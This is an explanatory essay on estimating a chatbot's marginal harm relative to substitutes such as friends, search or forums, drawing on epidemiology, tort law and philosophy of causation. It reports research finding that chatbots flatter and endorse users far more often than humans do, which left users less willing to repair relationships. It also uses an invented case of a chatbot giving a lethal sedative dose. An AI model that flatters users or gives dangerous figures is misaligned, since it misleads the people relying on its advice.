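# Measuring the marginal harm of a chatbot against the substitutes its users would otherwise use

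## What marginal harm is and what must be known to measure it

The marginal harm of a chatbot is the harm that occurs with it minus the harm that would have occurred in the same population if its users had turned to a substitute. The substitute may be a search engine, an online forum, social media, another person or nothing at all. Gross harm is all the harm in which a chatbot played some part, including harm that would have happened anyway. Marginal harm can be negative. A chatbot that sometimes gives bad advice still reduces harm overall if its users would have found worse advice elsewhere.

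Subtracting the harm of substitutes matters because chatbots now do work that friends, relatives and professionals also do. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) cites surveys in which 12% of American teenagers and more than 20% of young adults turn to chatbots for personal support. *MARIA* (Chen, Ma and colleagues, 2025) defines marginal risk as the risk of a new system minus the risk of a baseline, which is the state of the world that evaluators choose to measure against. Its example is an organisation that replaces one of its two human reviewers with a language model. The organisation can easily name the baseline because it knows how it used to review applications, but nobody keeps a similar record of what a person did after a quarrel before they turned to a chatbot.

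### A study of flattery and an objection to it

In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, published in *Science* in March 2026, Cheng, Lee and colleagues studied sycophancy, the tendency of chatbots to agree with, flatter or validate their users. They gave 11 language models requests for advice and accounts of bad behaviour, and counted how often the answers endorsed what the user had done or planned to do. On average, the models endorsed users 49% more often than humans did. On 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum whose members had judged the poster to be in the wrong, the models endorsed the poster's actions 51% of the time.

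The team then ran three experiments with 2,405 people. In the most lifelike one, 800 participants each recalled a real conflict and discussed it for eight turns with a chatbot that either endorsed their conduct or disapproved of it. People who talked to the endorsing chatbot rated themselves about one point more "in the right" on a seven-point scale, and were about half a point less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. The team concluded that sycophancy is "both prevalent and harmful".

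Ben Tappin, in *Are AI Chatbots Harmful or Beneficial?*, accepts the experiment but disputes what readers conclude from it. The experiment measured the effect of talking to a flattering chatbot instead of a condemning one. An earlier version of the paper on the experiment, which Cheng, Lee and colleagues posted in 2025, reports that the condemning chatbot was instructed to treat the user's actions as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable". Very few people with a quarrel on their minds would otherwise have sought out a chatbot with those instructions. They would have talked to a spouse, a friend or a colleague, or brooded alone, and a loyal friend may take their side just as readily as the flattering chatbot.

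The 49% figure has a similar weakness, because the human answers came largely from Reddit commenters and advice columnists, who were strangers to the person asking. Maier, Wong and colleagues (2026) also point out in *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* that people expect to argue on Reddit. Tappin does not say that friends flatter more than chatbots do, and the study did not compare the two.

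In a July 2026 letter to *Science*, Shaoshuai Meng of Peking University made the same point, writing that the human baselines might miss how people behave in real social life and that "Humans are also likely to behave sycophantically" (quoted in Simanaitis, 2026, *Consequences of A.I. Sycophancy*). In their reply, *Social calibration of sycophantic AI*, Cheng's team conceded that "any single human baseline is an imperfect comparison point", because people use a chatbot as adviser, editor and neutral outsider at once. They defended disinterested strangers as a fair standard for a product that many users take to be objective, and added that online crowdworkers gave similar results. They left open whether people close to the user would differ from the chatbots more or less than strangers do.

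Cheng and colleagues had no neutral chatbot in their experiments, because people often took neutral answers for tacit approval. Ibrahim and colleagues, a team that includes Cheng and Lee, later built one by removing the validating language from a model's replies. In a test with 1,099 people, a single conversation with a flattering chatbot did not make participants blame the other party more, or make them less willing to take that party's perspective, compared with a conversation with the neutral one. Blame and perspective-taking are different outcomes from feeling in the right or wanting to apologise, so both results may be correct. Still, given the null result, some of the original gap may have come from the condemning chatbot pushing people towards an apology.

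Tappin's objection therefore holds against one use of the *Science* study but not another. Comparing two models can help a company decide how far its model should side with users, but it is much less useful to a legislator who wants to know whether chatbots have made people worse at settling quarrels. Cheng and colleagues suggest that flattery passed off as neutral advice might leave users worse off than no advice at all, but none of their experiments included a group that received no advice.

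### The same person in two situations

Statisticians make the comparison exact with what they call potential outcomes. Take one user, one kind of harm and one period of time. Let Y(chatbot) equal 1 if the user would come to that harm after using the chatbot, and 0 if not. Let Y(substitute) record the same thing for the same user over the same period, had the user gone to the substitute. The chatbot's effect on that user is

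Y(chatbot) − Y(substitute).

A result of 1 means that the chatbot caused a harm the user would otherwise have avoided, and −1 means that it prevented a harm the user would otherwise have suffered. A result of 0 means that the user would have been fine either way or harmed either way.

Both terms need precise definitions. Hernán and Robins (2024) write in *Causal Inference* that "the causal effect of aspirin" is meaningless until someone says how much aspirin, for how long, and compared with what. "The effect of chatbots" has the same problem, and it also covers many versions of the exposure, the word epidemiologists use for contact with whatever they are studying. An hour a day with a companion app is a different exposure from one question about a rash.

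Nobody can observe both outcomes for the same person. If someone took the quarrel to a chatbot, researchers can't see what would have happened if that person had taken it to a friend that evening instead. Morrison's *Introduction to causal inference* calls this the fundamental problem of causal inference, citing Holland (1986). Researchers therefore estimate average effects over groups rather than effects on individuals.

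The average of a yes-or-no outcome is a risk, the proportion of a group that comes to harm in the stated period. Subtracting one risk from another gives the risk difference, and dividing one by the other gives the risk ratio. In the *Science* study, participants wrote letters to the other person in the conflict, and 75% apologised or admitted fault after disapproving answers, against 50% after flattering ones. If a letter that does neither counts as the harm, the risk is 25% after disapproving answers and 50% after flattering ones, so the risk difference is 25 percentage points and the risk ratio is 2.

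The two measures can leave very different impressions. UC Davis' *A Definition of Causal Effect* describes a treatment that raises a risk from one in a million to three in a million. The risk ratio is 3, and the treatment adds two cases per million people. The headline figure on sycophancy can be read as either measure. On general advice questions, humans endorsed the user 39% of the time and the models "48% more". The models' rate was about 87% if that means percentage points, or about 58% if it means a relative increase. The study's chart labels each model with its difference from the human rate, which suggests percentage points.

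A treatment can also harm some people even when its average effect is zero. Hernán and Robins imagine a family of 20 people in which ten would die if all 20 had a heart transplant and ten would die if none did. The average effect is zero, but the transplants would kill six people who would otherwise have lived and save six others. Similarly, a chatbot that adds no harm on average may have injured many users, provided that it protected as many others.

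### Confounding, randomisation and the people who actually use chatbots

Comparing people who use chatbots with people who don't can give a wrong estimate of the average effect, because differences that already existed between the two groups can be mixed in with the effect of chatbots. Epidemiologists call this confounding. Surveys have found more anxiety and depression among people who often have personal conversations with AI, but Ibrahim and colleagues note that the direction of the link is unclear. Chatbots may make people depressed, and depressed people may also be more likely to want something to talk to. Confounding can produce an association even when there is no average effect. In the transplant family, where the average effect is exactly zero, UC Davis gives a death rate of 54% among those who had the operation and 43% among those who did not.

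Randomisation is the standard remedy. If a coin toss decides who gets the chatbot, the two groups will be alike on average in everything else, including how unhappy they were beforehand, so a later difference larger than chance would produce comes from the assignment. But randomisation only allows a comparison between the conditions the experimenters chose. The *Science* experiments used random assignment throughout, and Tappin's objection still applies to them.

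A trial that recruits adults at large estimates the average effect if everyone in that group used the chatbot, including people who would never ask one about their marriage. Marginal harm concerns the people who do ask, who may react differently and may have worse alternatives. *I had nobody to turn to* (2026), a study of LGBTQ+ people's use of chatbots for health and relationship advice, reports that some participants valued the agreeable tone because they had no comparable network of people to support them. A trial that compares the chatbot with a sympathetic friend does not measure marginal harm for these users, because such a friend is not their alternative.

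### One chatbot, three verdicts

Some invented figures show how much the answer can vary. Suppose a million people consult a chatbot about a quarrel, and the harm being measured is a lasting break with the other person that the user comes to regret. With the chatbot, 20 in every 1,000 users suffer this harm.

| What users would otherwise have consulted | Risk with the substitute, per 1,000 | Risk difference, per 1,000 | Risk ratio |
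|---|---|---|---|
| A level-headed friend | 12 | +8 | 1.67 |
| A search engine | 20 | 0 | 1.00 |
| A forum that urges people to cut ties | 35 | −15 | 0.57 |

Every row has the same chatbot, with the same transcripts and 20 regretted breaks. The chatbot is harmful compared with the friend, neutral compared with search and beneficial compared with the forum.

Without the chatbot, real users would divide among all three substitutes. A substitute's diversion share is the fraction of chatbot use that would move to it. If half the users would have gone to the friend, 30% to search and 20% to the forum, and each group runs the same risk with the chatbot, the average risk without it is 19 per 1,000. The chatbot then adds one regretted break per 1,000 users. A modest error in the diversion shares can change the sign of this result. If a further fifth of all users would have gone to the forum instead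 of the friend, the risk without the chatbot is 23.6 per 1,000, and the chatbot prevents 3.6 regretted breaks per 1,000 users.

Research has found something like this pattern. Tappin describes experiments on beliefs about crime rates and vaccine safety in which chatbot users ended up better informed than people who looked nothing up, but no different from people who searched the internet. Results were mixed when chatbots were compared with material written by experts. In his examples on loneliness, the results also vary with the comparison.

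### Four quantities that people confuse

In public arguments about chatbots, people tend to conflate conversations that look harmful, harms in which a chatbot played a part, harm added per user, and harm added across a population. An estimate of one is often a poor guide to the others.

Conversations that look harmful are the easiest to count, since software can grade thousands of transcripts. Maier and colleagues tested how much such a count reveals about behaviour. Their participants decided how to split a £97 lottery prize between themselves and a malaria charity, after a live chat with ChatGPT-5.5, a live chat with another participant, or no advice. The chatbot affirmed what the participant had in mind in 87% of conversations, and the human advisers did so in 47%. Average donations were £25.80 after the chatbot, £28.30 after the human and £30.40 with no advice, differences small enough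 to be due to chance. The large difference in affirmation therefore did not produce a detectable difference in donations. However, the evidence for no effect is fairly weak, particularly between the chatbot and no advice, and a result about a small windfall may not apply to larger personal decisions, such as those about a marriage.

Gross harm is all the harm in which a chatbot played a part. Moore, Mehta and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs*, studied the conversations of 19 users who reported psychological harm from chatbots. Records like these can show how a delusion and a chatbot's replies reinforce each other over weeks. They don't show what these people would have gone through without the chatbot, and they probably miss people whom a chatbot steadied, who have little reason to join a support group for its victims. In the invented example,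 gross harm is 20,000 regretted breaks, each recorded in a transcript. With the first set of diversion shares, the same million users would have suffered 19,000 breaks without the chatbot, so the marginal harm is 1,000. This is the difference between the 4,000 breaks the chatbot adds among users who would have gone to the friend and the 3,000 it prevents among those who would have gone to the forum.

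Harm added per user is the average of Y(chatbot) − Y(substitute) among actual users, one per 1,000 in that version of the example. Multiplying it by the million users gives the 1,000 added cases across the population. Ibrahim and colleagues make the point that small individual effects can add up to something considerable when a product has hundreds of millions of users, and the same arithmetic can make a severe effect on a very small group almost invisible in a national total. (The share of all cases that the added ones represent is a further quantity, which epidemiologists call the population attributable fraction.)

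The multiplication leaves out people who never used the chatbot. The other person in the quarrel, for example, may be hurt by not getting an apology. Widespread use can also change the substitutes. Tappin remarks that when nearly everyone has a chatbot, the friend you would have called may be busy with theirs. In that case, taking the chatbot away from one person would give a different answer from taking it away from everyone.

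### What an estimate needs

To measure a chatbot's marginal harm, an evaluator first has to know how many people use it and who they are. Use by a lonely teenager may carry quite different risks from use by a middle-aged accountant. The evaluator also has to know what people use it for, because the alternatives depend on the purpose. Someone with a question about tax would probably have searched the web, while someone in despair might have called a sister or told no one. Company records can help with both, though log entries seldom include the user's age or state of mind.

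Measuring marginal harm also requires knowing the substitutes and their diversion shares, meaning the fraction of users who would turn to each one. No log records these, because they concern what users would have done without the chatbot. Researchers can ask users what they think they would have done, or run experiments that take the chatbot away and observe what users do instead.

The last inputs are the risk of harm with the chatbot and the risk with each substitute, measured for the same kind of person, over the same period and by the same definition of harm. Estimates of the chatbot's risk go out of date quickly. Cheng and colleagues tested their 11 models between March and August 2025, and companies have replaced most of them since. The risks of the substitutes change more slowly, but researchers have measured few of them in a form that allows a comparison. For example, before there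 were chatbots to compare with, hardly anyone had reason to record how often a friend's advice ends in a break that somebody regrets.

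## What law and philosophy mean by causing a harm that would have happened anyway

An estimate of marginal harm excludes harm that would have happened anyway. Lawyers and philosophers have long argued over whether a person accused of causing harm can exclude it too. An invented case shows where their answers differ.

A man who can't sleep asks a chatbot how much of a herbal sedative he can safely take. The chatbot gives a figure ten times too high, and he takes that much and dies. Without the chatbot, he would have used a search engine, found the same wrong figure at the top of the results and believed it. The chatbot seems to have had a part in his death, even though he would have died without it.

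### The but-for test

Under the but-for test, an act caused a harm if the harm would not have occurred without the act. Wright and Puppe (2016), in *Causation*, describe it as the test that lawyers and philosophers usually assume. Robertson (2009) breaks it into steps. A lawyer identifies the injury and the conduct at issue, imagines the conduct "corrected to the extent necessary to make it non-negligent", changes nothing else, and asks whether the victim would probably have escaped the injury.

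For the man with the sedative, the result of the but-for test depends on what we imagine in place of the chatbot's wrong answer. If the chatbot had given the right dose, he would have taken it and lived, so the wrong figure was a but-for cause of his death. It was not a but-for cause if we instead imagine the chatbot declining to answer, because he would then have searched and died anyway. Anyone estimating marginal harm compares the chatbot with its substitutes, in this case the search, while a negligence lawyer may compare the wrong answer with a correct one. They can therefore reach opposite results about the same death without either making a mistake.

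Deciding what someone would have done instead is an old problem. Wright and Puppe mention a driver who was going ten miles an hour over the limit. If he had not been speeding, he might have driven at the limit, driven more slowly, or spent the day playing golf. Courts keep the question manageable by changing only the conduct at issue, but they often still have to speculate. The but-for test has a different problem when everyone agrees on the alternative and the harm happens regardless. Suppose, then, that if the chatbot had not given its figure, it would have given no answer and the user would have done the search.

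### Two fires and a broken bottle

Two fires, each big enough to burn down a house, merge and burn it down. This is a case of overdetermination, in which two or more causes are each enough to produce the harm. If either fire had been absent, the other would still have destroyed the house, so neither caused the loss under the but-for test. The owner would then have no claim against anyone, even if two careless people had started the fires.

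American courts have decided similar cases. According to H2O's casebook summary of *Jacob Anderson v. Minneapolis, St. Paul & Sault Ste. Marie Railway Company*, a locomotive started a fire that spread, and the railway blamed the damage on other fires of unknown origin. The trial did not establish which fire had burned the plaintiff's property, or whether they had burned it together. In 1920 the Minnesota court upheld the railway's liability because its fire had been a "material element" in the destruction. In *Kingston v. Chicago NW Ry. Co*, from 1927, a Wisconsin court treated two fires as "of comparatively equal rank" and held a railway liable because it was responsible for one of them. Wright and Puppe point out that the *Anderson* court never required proof that the railway's fire could have done the damage alone, although lawyers often cite the case as one in which each fire was sufficient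 to do so.

The sedative case would resemble the house case if the man had read both the chatbot's answer and the web page before taking anything, and if either alone would have convinced him. In the original story, he read only the chatbot's answer, so it is a case of pre-emption, in which one cause acts before another can.

*Causes and Explanations* (Halpern and Pearl, 2008) takes the standard example of pre-emption from the philosopher Ned Hall. Two children throw rocks at a bottle. Suzy's rock arrives first and shatters it. Billy's throw was just as accurate, and his rock would have shattered the bottle if hers had not. By the but-for test, Suzy did not cause the bottle to break, although almost everyone would say she broke it.

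Wright and Puppe object to saving the but-for test by describing the harm in more detail, because with enough detail anything becomes a cause. Suppose the man died at 11.40 and would have died at 11.45 if he had needed to search. The chatbot was then a but-for cause of his death at 11.40. In the same way, if the description of an injury includes the victim's hat, then putting on the hat helped to cause the injury.

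Halpern and Pearl discuss a similar case, in which heavy rain in April stops a forest from burning in May, and lightning ignites it in June. They conclude that the rain caused the fire to happen in June instead of May, but did not cause the fire. An evaluator of marginal harm has to be equally careful about timing. A count of deaths per year will not show a difference of five minutes in when someone dies, but a difference of five years is a large loss of life.

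### A necessary element of a sufficient set

Wright proposed a more thorough repair in 1985, building on work by the legal philosophers Herbert Hart and Tony Honoré. Under his NESS (necessary element of a sufficient set) test, a condition is a cause if it belonged to a set of conditions that were all present and together enough to produce the harm, and the others would not have been enough without it.

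With the two fires, one such group consists of the first fire, oxygen, dry fuel and a house still standing. The first fire is necessary to this group because the second fire is not in it. A matching group has the second fire in place of the first, so both fires are causes. If the second fire arrives after the house has burned down, its group lacks a standing house, so it is not a cause of the destruction, even though it would have destroyed the house if it had arrived an hour earlier.

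For the man with the sedative, a group of conditions sufficient for his death might include the chatbot's figure, his belief in it, the bottle in his cupboard and the absence of anyone to stop him. Without the figure, the other conditions would not have killed him, so the chatbot's answer was a cause. A sufficient group containing the web page would also have to include his reading it. He never read it, so the page was not a cause. If he had read and believed both the answer and the page, both would have been causes.

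Wright also offers a simpler standard, under which information contributed to a decision if the person considered it and counted it in favour of what they did. This standard is easy to meet, even for a chatbot that only agrees with its user. By this standard, ChatGPT's approval may have contributed to many of the donation decisions in the experiment by Maier and colleagues, even though it had no detectable effect on the amounts.

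Even Wright and Puppe disagree about what the test counts as a cause. Suppose a motion needs 20 votes, one member casts 20 in favour, and another casts ten. Wright counts the smaller block as a cause, because its ten votes and ten from the larger block make 20. Puppe does not, because only the larger block was enough by itself. The same disagreement would arise over a chatbot's lukewarm endorsement if the user had already found a fully convincing forum post.

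The meaning of "sufficient" is also in some doubt. Fumerton and Kress (2001), in *Causation and the Law*, distinguish lawful sufficiency from causal sufficiency. The difference matters when a victim drinks a fatal poison with no antidote but is beheaded before it takes effect. The poison was lawfully sufficient for her death because, given the laws of nature, it guaranteed that she would be dead by evening. If a sufficient set of conditions must be one that actually caused the death, the poison does not qualify, but then the test seems to rely on the idea of causation it was meant to explain. Wright and Puppe reply that a full account of death by poisoning includes every stage of the process, and in her case the later stages never happened.

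### The rule in the Restatement

The American Law Institute's Restatements summarize American law, and judges often follow them. The second Restatement of tort law, from 1965, generally ruled out liability for harm that would have happened anyway. It made an exception, quoted in Bloomberg Law's *Putting the `but for' Back into Concurrent Causation*, for cases where two forces are "actively operating", one of them due to negligence, and each is enough on its own to cause the harm.

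The third Restatement, from 2010, makes the but-for test its general rule in section 26. Under section 27, which covers multiple sufficient causes, if each of several acts alone would have caused the harm at the same time, each counts as a factual cause. Sebok, in *Damages*, calls this the "Anderson Rule", after the Minnesota fire. Sebok (2024) explains that when there are two wrongful causes, the result is a completed tort.

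The rule works well if the man read both sources and either would have persuaded him. It is harder to apply if he read only the chatbot's answer. The web page was available but had no effect on him, so there were not two simultaneous causes. A lawyer would have to treat the case as pre-emption and would probably argue that the chatbot's answer caused the harm.

Wright and Puppe think the rule's wording amounts to ignoring the competing cause, and prefer the official comments on section 27, which come closer to NESS. Weigand (2019), in *Tort Law—The Wrongful Demise of But For Causation*, argues that the idea of a causal set in those comments could let courts find causation where the defendant's conduct was neither necessary for the harm nor sufficient to produce it. A chatbot whose mild agreement was one of several influences on a decision could fall into that category.

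### Halpern and Pearl's equations

Halpern and Pearl, both computer scientists, set out a causal story as a list of variables and equations. Let C equal 1 if the chatbot supplies the wrong figure, S equal 1 if the man finds it by searching, and D equal 1 if he dies. Each is 0 otherwise. The man searches only if the chatbot gives him nothing, and the figure kills him wherever he gets it:

S = 1 − C

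D = 1 if C = 1 or S = 1

In the actual case, C = 1, S = 0 and D = 1. The but-for test sets C to 0. S then becomes 1 and D stays at 1, so the chatbot makes no difference.

Halpern and Pearl's definition of a cause has three conditions. The proposed cause and the harm must both have happened. It must be possible to fix the other variables so that changing the proposed cause removes the harm, without disturbing the process by which the harm actually came about. The cause must contain nothing superfluous, since otherwise "dropping a match and sneezing" would count as a cause of a forest fire.

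The second condition deals with pre-emption. If we hold S at 0, its actual value, and set C to 0, the man gets the figure from nobody and lives, so the chatbot's answer was a cause of his death. Suzy's throw also counts as a cause once the model records whose rock hit the bottle. Billy's rock did not hit it, and if we hold that fact fixed and remove Suzy's throw, the bottle survives.

If the man read both sources, S and C both equal 1, and S no longer depends on C. Halpern and Pearl allow S to be set to 0, contrary to fact. His death then depends on the chatbot, so the chatbot is a cause. The web page is a cause by the same reasoning.

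*A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality* (Halpern, 2015) later tightened the definition so that other variables can be held only at their actual values. The verdict is unchanged for the man who read only the chatbot's answer. For the man who read both, the chatbot's answer and the web page together are now the cause, and each alone is only "part of a cause". Halpern thinks that what people ordinarily call causes are often parts in this sense.

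These verdicts depend on the choice of variables, and Halpern and Pearl call that dependence "a feature of our model, not a bug". Someone could leave the search out of the model and include only the fact that the man dies whether or not the chatbot answers. The chatbot would then not be a cause, because the model would have nothing to hold fixed. Halpern and Pearl argue that people should debate which model describes the situation better, as lawyers already do.

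Another of Halpern's examples raises a more awkward problem for the chatbot case. An engineer flips a switch, sending a train down the right-hand track instead of the left. The tracks rejoin further on, so the train arrives either way, and few people would say flipping the switch caused it to arrive. But if we undo the flip while holding fixed the fact that the train did not take the left track, the train takes neither track and never arrives, which makes the flip a cause.

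Halpern's solution is to exclude possibilities less normal than what really happened, such as a train that fails to go left when the switch is set to the left. But the same equations describe the chatbot case, with the chatbot's answer in place of the flip of the switch and the search in place of the left-hand track. It might also seem abnormal for a man determined to find a dose to give up as soon as a chatbot declines to answer. If so, excluding that possibility would mean that the chatbot was not a cause of his death.

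The best reply is probably that the chatbot's answer is more like the right-hand track than the switch. The man chose the route when he asked a chatbot instead of searching, and its answer gave him the fatal figure. This distinction seems reasonable, but it comes from judgement about the story, since the equations are the same.

Researchers have not agreed on any version of the definition. In *Causal Sufficiency and Actual Causation*, Beckers (2021) counts dozens of papers that try to improve on Pearl's account, besides Pearl and Halpern's own revisions.

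### Harm as being worse off

Some philosophers would grant that the chatbot caused the man's death and still deny that it harmed him. On the counterfactual comparative account, an act harms someone if they would have been better off overall without it, and benefits them if they would have been worse off. The man would have died even without the chatbot's answer, so on this account the answer did not harm him. Richens, Beard and Thompson (2022), in *Counterfactual harm*, call this the most widely accepted definition of harm. It is also the definition closest to marginal harm.

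The main objection comes from pre-emption. In an example Richens and colleagues take from the philosopher Ben Bradley, Alice steals Bob's golf clubs, but Eve would have stolen them a moment later if Alice had not. Bob is no worse off than he would have been, so by this account Alice has not harmed him, which seems absurd.

One reply is to define harm without comparing what happened with what would have happened otherwise. On Elizabeth Harman's account, as Richens and colleagues report it, a person harms someone by causing pain, disease, deformity, disability or death. The chatbot would then have harmed the man by causing his death. But the account needs a theory of causation, with all the difficulties already described. It is also hard to apply to losses that leave the victim well off. A thief who takes half of someone's lottery winnings has plainly harmed them, even though the winner is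 still rich.

Another reply is that claims about harm always involve some comparison, and that people can choose it. Alastair Norcross argued in *Harming in Context* (2005) that the context of a conversation determines the relevant alternative. Richens and colleagues turn a similar idea into a formula. Suppose an agent took action a in circumstances x, with outcome y. The harm, compared with a default action ā, is

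h(a, x, y) = Σ P(Y(ā) = y* | a, x, y) × max{0, U(ā, x, y*) − U(a, x, y)},

where the sum runs over every outcome y* that the default action might have produced. P is the probability of that outcome, given what actually happened, and U measures how good an outcome is for the person affected. The "max" keeps gains from cancelling losses, since the formula counts a case only if the person would have done better under the default. A matching formula with the two utilities reversed gives the benefit.

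Their first example is a disease that kills half of untreated patients. Treatment 1 cures 60% of patients and does nothing for the rest. Treatment 2 cures 80% and kills 20%. The results below rest on the simplest assumption, that a patient's response to treatment is unrelated to whether they would have recovered without it.

| | Patients who recover | Patients saved by treatment | Patients killed by treatment | Net gain in survival |
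|---|---|---|---|---|
| No treatment | 50% | – | – | – |
| Treatment 1 | 80% | 30% | 0% | 30 points |
| Treatment 2 | 80% | 40% | 10% | 30 points |

Both treatments raise survival by 30 percentage points, but only the second kills people who would have lived. Richens and colleagues prove that expected benefit minus expected harm always equals the difference in average outcome. Marginal harm is that difference with the sign reversed, so it is the same for both treatments. A randomised trial can measure the difference, but dividing it into people saved and people killed also requires knowing how each treatment works, because nobody sees the same patient both treated and untreated.

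If survival is worth 1 and death 0, the formula gives a harm of 0 for the man with the sedative when the default is no answer followed by a search, and a harm of 1 when the default is a correct answer. Richens and colleagues leave the choice of default to whoever is measuring the harm, just as a doctor running a trial decides whether to compare a drug with a placebo or with an older drug.

For pre-emption, they add a choice between total harm and direct harm. The total harm of Alice's theft is 0, because Eve would otherwise have robbed Bob. The direct harm is calculated by assuming that Eve still does what she actually did, which was nothing. Bob would then have kept his clubs if Alice hadn't stolen them, so the direct harm is 1. Likewise, the chatbot's total harm to the man is 0 and its direct harm is 1.

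Richens and colleagues think that whether direct or total harm is the right measure depends on the case. In one of their cases, Alice steals a dollar from Bob and so stops Eve from stealing two. In another, Eve is about to torture Bob to death, and Alice, who is too far away to rescue him, shoots him to spare him the pain. The same equations describe both cases, but most people would say that Alice harmed Bob by stealing from him but not by shooting him. Richens and colleagues conclude that direct harm is the right measure for the theft and total harm for the shooting, because Alice shot Bob in order to spare him the torture.

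Chatbots could produce either pattern. One might carelessly recommend a dangerous dose to someone who would otherwise have found a lethal one on a forum. Another, unable to dissuade a determined user, might persuade them to take a less dangerous dose. Both have negative marginal harm, but the careless one looks more like Alice the thief.

Beckers, Chockler and Halpern (2022) prefer a single definition in *A Causal Analysis of Harm*. Roughly, an act harms someone if it causes an outcome worse than a default level of wellbeing and a different act could have led to a better outcome. By this definition, the chatbot would have harmed the man.

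Richens and colleagues respond with the example of a drowning soldier whose officer decides not to swim out to him. One enemy sniper will shoot the soldier if the officer tries to save him, and another will shoot if he does not, so the soldier dies either way. Yet if we assume that the sniper who held his fire would also have held it during a rescue, the rescue would have succeeded, and the officer's decision counts as harming the soldier. Richens and colleagues think this is wrong. Their objection is fair, but they make the same kind of assumption about Eve to explain why Alice harmed Bob, so someone still has to judge when the assumption is right.

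### Someone else would have sold it

People who sell weapons or drugs sometimes defend themselves by saying that someone else would have made the sale if they had refused. A chatbot company makes the same argument when it says that users could have found the information through a search. In *It Makes No Difference Whether or Not I Do It* (1975), the philosopher Jonathan Glover distinguished this excuse from the excuse that one's own contribution is too small to matter.

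Glover rejected the excuse that one person's contribution to a harm is too small to matter. He imagined a hundred bandits raiding a village where a hundred people are each about to eat a bowl of a hundred beans. If each bandit takes one bowl, each has clearly deprived somebody of lunch. If each bandit instead takes one bean from every bowl, all the bowls still end up empty, though no villager would notice the loss of a single bean. Glover concluded that each bandit is responsible for a share of the harm even when nobody can perceive that share.

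His argument does not directly address the case of a replaceable seller, whose refusal might leave just as many weapons in circulation. Glover pointed out that such a seller's claim to make no difference is often false, because taking part has side effects, such as encouraging other people to join in. The same claim about a chatbot needs the same check, because a search may return the same figure alongside three pages that contradict it, or take long enough for the user to think again.

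Derek Parfit considered cases in which the harm would have happened anyway. In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), two people shoot a third at the same moment, and either shot would have killed him. Neither has made the victim worse off, given what the other did. Parfit held that an act can be wrong even if it harms no one by itself, because it is one of a set of acts that together harm someone. On his account, the people responsible are the smallest group whose members could have prevented the harm by all acting differently. Requiring the smallest group excludes bystanders, who could otherwise be added to it.

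Parfit's argument fits the two fires better than it fits Alice and Eve, because Eve never stole anything. The sedative case falls between them, because whoever put the wrong figure on the web did act, but this man never saw the page.

The argument also matters for estimates of marginal harm. Suppose 100 people a year die because of the wrong figure, which they can find on a chatbot, a reference website and a forum. Anyone who failed to find it in one place would look in another. If only one source removes it, all 100 people still die, so each source has a marginal harm of zero. If all three remove it, nobody dies. The three marginal harms therefore add up to zero, although the sources together cause 100 deaths a year.

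If each of the three companies looked only at its own marginal harm, none would have a reason to act. Evaluators can avoid this problem by also estimating what would happen if several sources changed at once. This is especially important when the most likely substitute for one chatbot is another with the same fault.

### Causing a harm and adding to the total

Courts sometimes consider that a harm would have happened anyway, but they need not do so when deciding causation. Wright and Puppe treat this as a separate limit on liability, which they call the "no worse off" limitation. Under it, a defendant who caused an injury may still escape liability if the victim would almost certainly have suffered it anyway from a cause for which nobody was legally responsible.

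In an email discussion with other legal scholars, Wright explained that a defendant's wrong leaves the victim no worse off if an innocent cause would have produced the same injury. But the defendant remains liable if the only alternative was another person's wrong, since otherwise two wrongdoers could each escape liability by pointing to the other. *Causation (Contribution) and the “No Worse Off” Limitation on Liability* (Wright 2022) criticises a draft of the third Restatement for rejecting this "no worse off" limitation.

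Suppose the web page was wrong because its publisher had been negligent. On Wright's view, the company behind the chatbot could be liable for the man's death if its own conduct was wrongful. Suppose instead that, without the chatbot, the man would have misread an accurate label and taken the same dose. The company would then have caused his death but would owe nothing for it. The chatbot's marginal harm is zero in both cases, so it cannot determine whether the company is liable.

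A positive marginal harm does not establish responsibility either. A sleepless man might get sound advice from a chatbot and therefore not phone his sister, who would have heard him slurring his words and called an ambulance. If he then dies of a stroke, his death adds one to the chatbot's marginal harm. His use of the chatbot was a but-for cause of his death, but there may have been nothing wrong with the advice. As Wright and Puppe explain, a defendant is legally responsible only if the wrongful aspect of their conduct caused the injury.

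Marginal harm is the right measure for a regulator deciding whether to withdraw a chatbot, because it measures how many deaths the withdrawal would prevent. Deciding who should be held responsible for the first man's death requires other facts, including what the chatbot told him, whether he relied on it, and what the company should have done to prevent the error.

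## How large a share of harm can be attributed to the chatbot

If withdrawing a chatbot would prevent 80 deaths a year, a regulator will want to know whether that is out of 100 deaths or 100,000. Epidemiologists measure this with the population attributable fraction, the share of all cases in a population that would not have occurred without the exposure.

Mansournia and Altman (2018), in *Population attributable fraction*, define the share of cases attributable to an exposure as (O − E)/O, where O is the number of cases observed and E is the number expected without the exposure. Their example is Richard Doll's work on smoking in England and Wales around 1950. Doll counted 11,189 lung cancer deaths and estimated that 1,875 would have occurred if nobody had smoked, so the share attributable to smoking was 83%.

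Without the chatbot, its users would often have taken their questions somewhere else, and the standard formulas for calculating the attributable share of harm leave this out. Doll did not need to account for substitutes when he studied smoking.

### Two formulas for one number

In an invented population of a million people, 40% use the chatbot and 60% use nothing (no chatbot, search engine or forum). Those who use nothing have a 0.1% risk of some harm over a year, and the chatbot has a risk ratio of 1.5 compared with using nothing. We also assume that the two groups would have run the same risk if nobody had used the chatbot.

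The 600,000 non-users, whose risk is 0.1%, then have 600 cases. The 400,000 users, whose risk is 0.15%, also have 600. If the users had used nothing, their risk would have been 0.1% too, and they would have had 400 cases. The chatbot therefore accounts for 200 of the 1,200 cases, or 16.7%.

The same steps give a general formula. Let B be the base risk, p the share of people exposed and RR the risk ratio. Non-users contribute (1 − p)B to the average risk and users contribute p × RR × B, which add up to

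B[1 + p(RR − 1)].

Without the exposure, the average risk would be B. Subtracting B and dividing by the total gives

population attributable fraction = p(RR − 1) / [1 + p(RR − 1)].

Morton Levin introduced this formula in 1953, also for smoking and lung cancer. B cancels out, so the formula doesn't require the base risk. In the example, p(RR − 1) is 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2, so the attributable share is 0.2/1.2, or 16.7%.

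A second formula, from the epidemiologist Olli Miettinen, starts from the people who came to harm. Half of the 1,200 cases are among chatbot users, and only these can be due to the chatbot. Users have 1.5 cases for every one they would otherwise have had, so a third of their cases are extra. A third of a half is a sixth, or 16.7% again. If p_c is the exposed share among cases, then

population attributable fraction = p_c(RR − 1)/RR.

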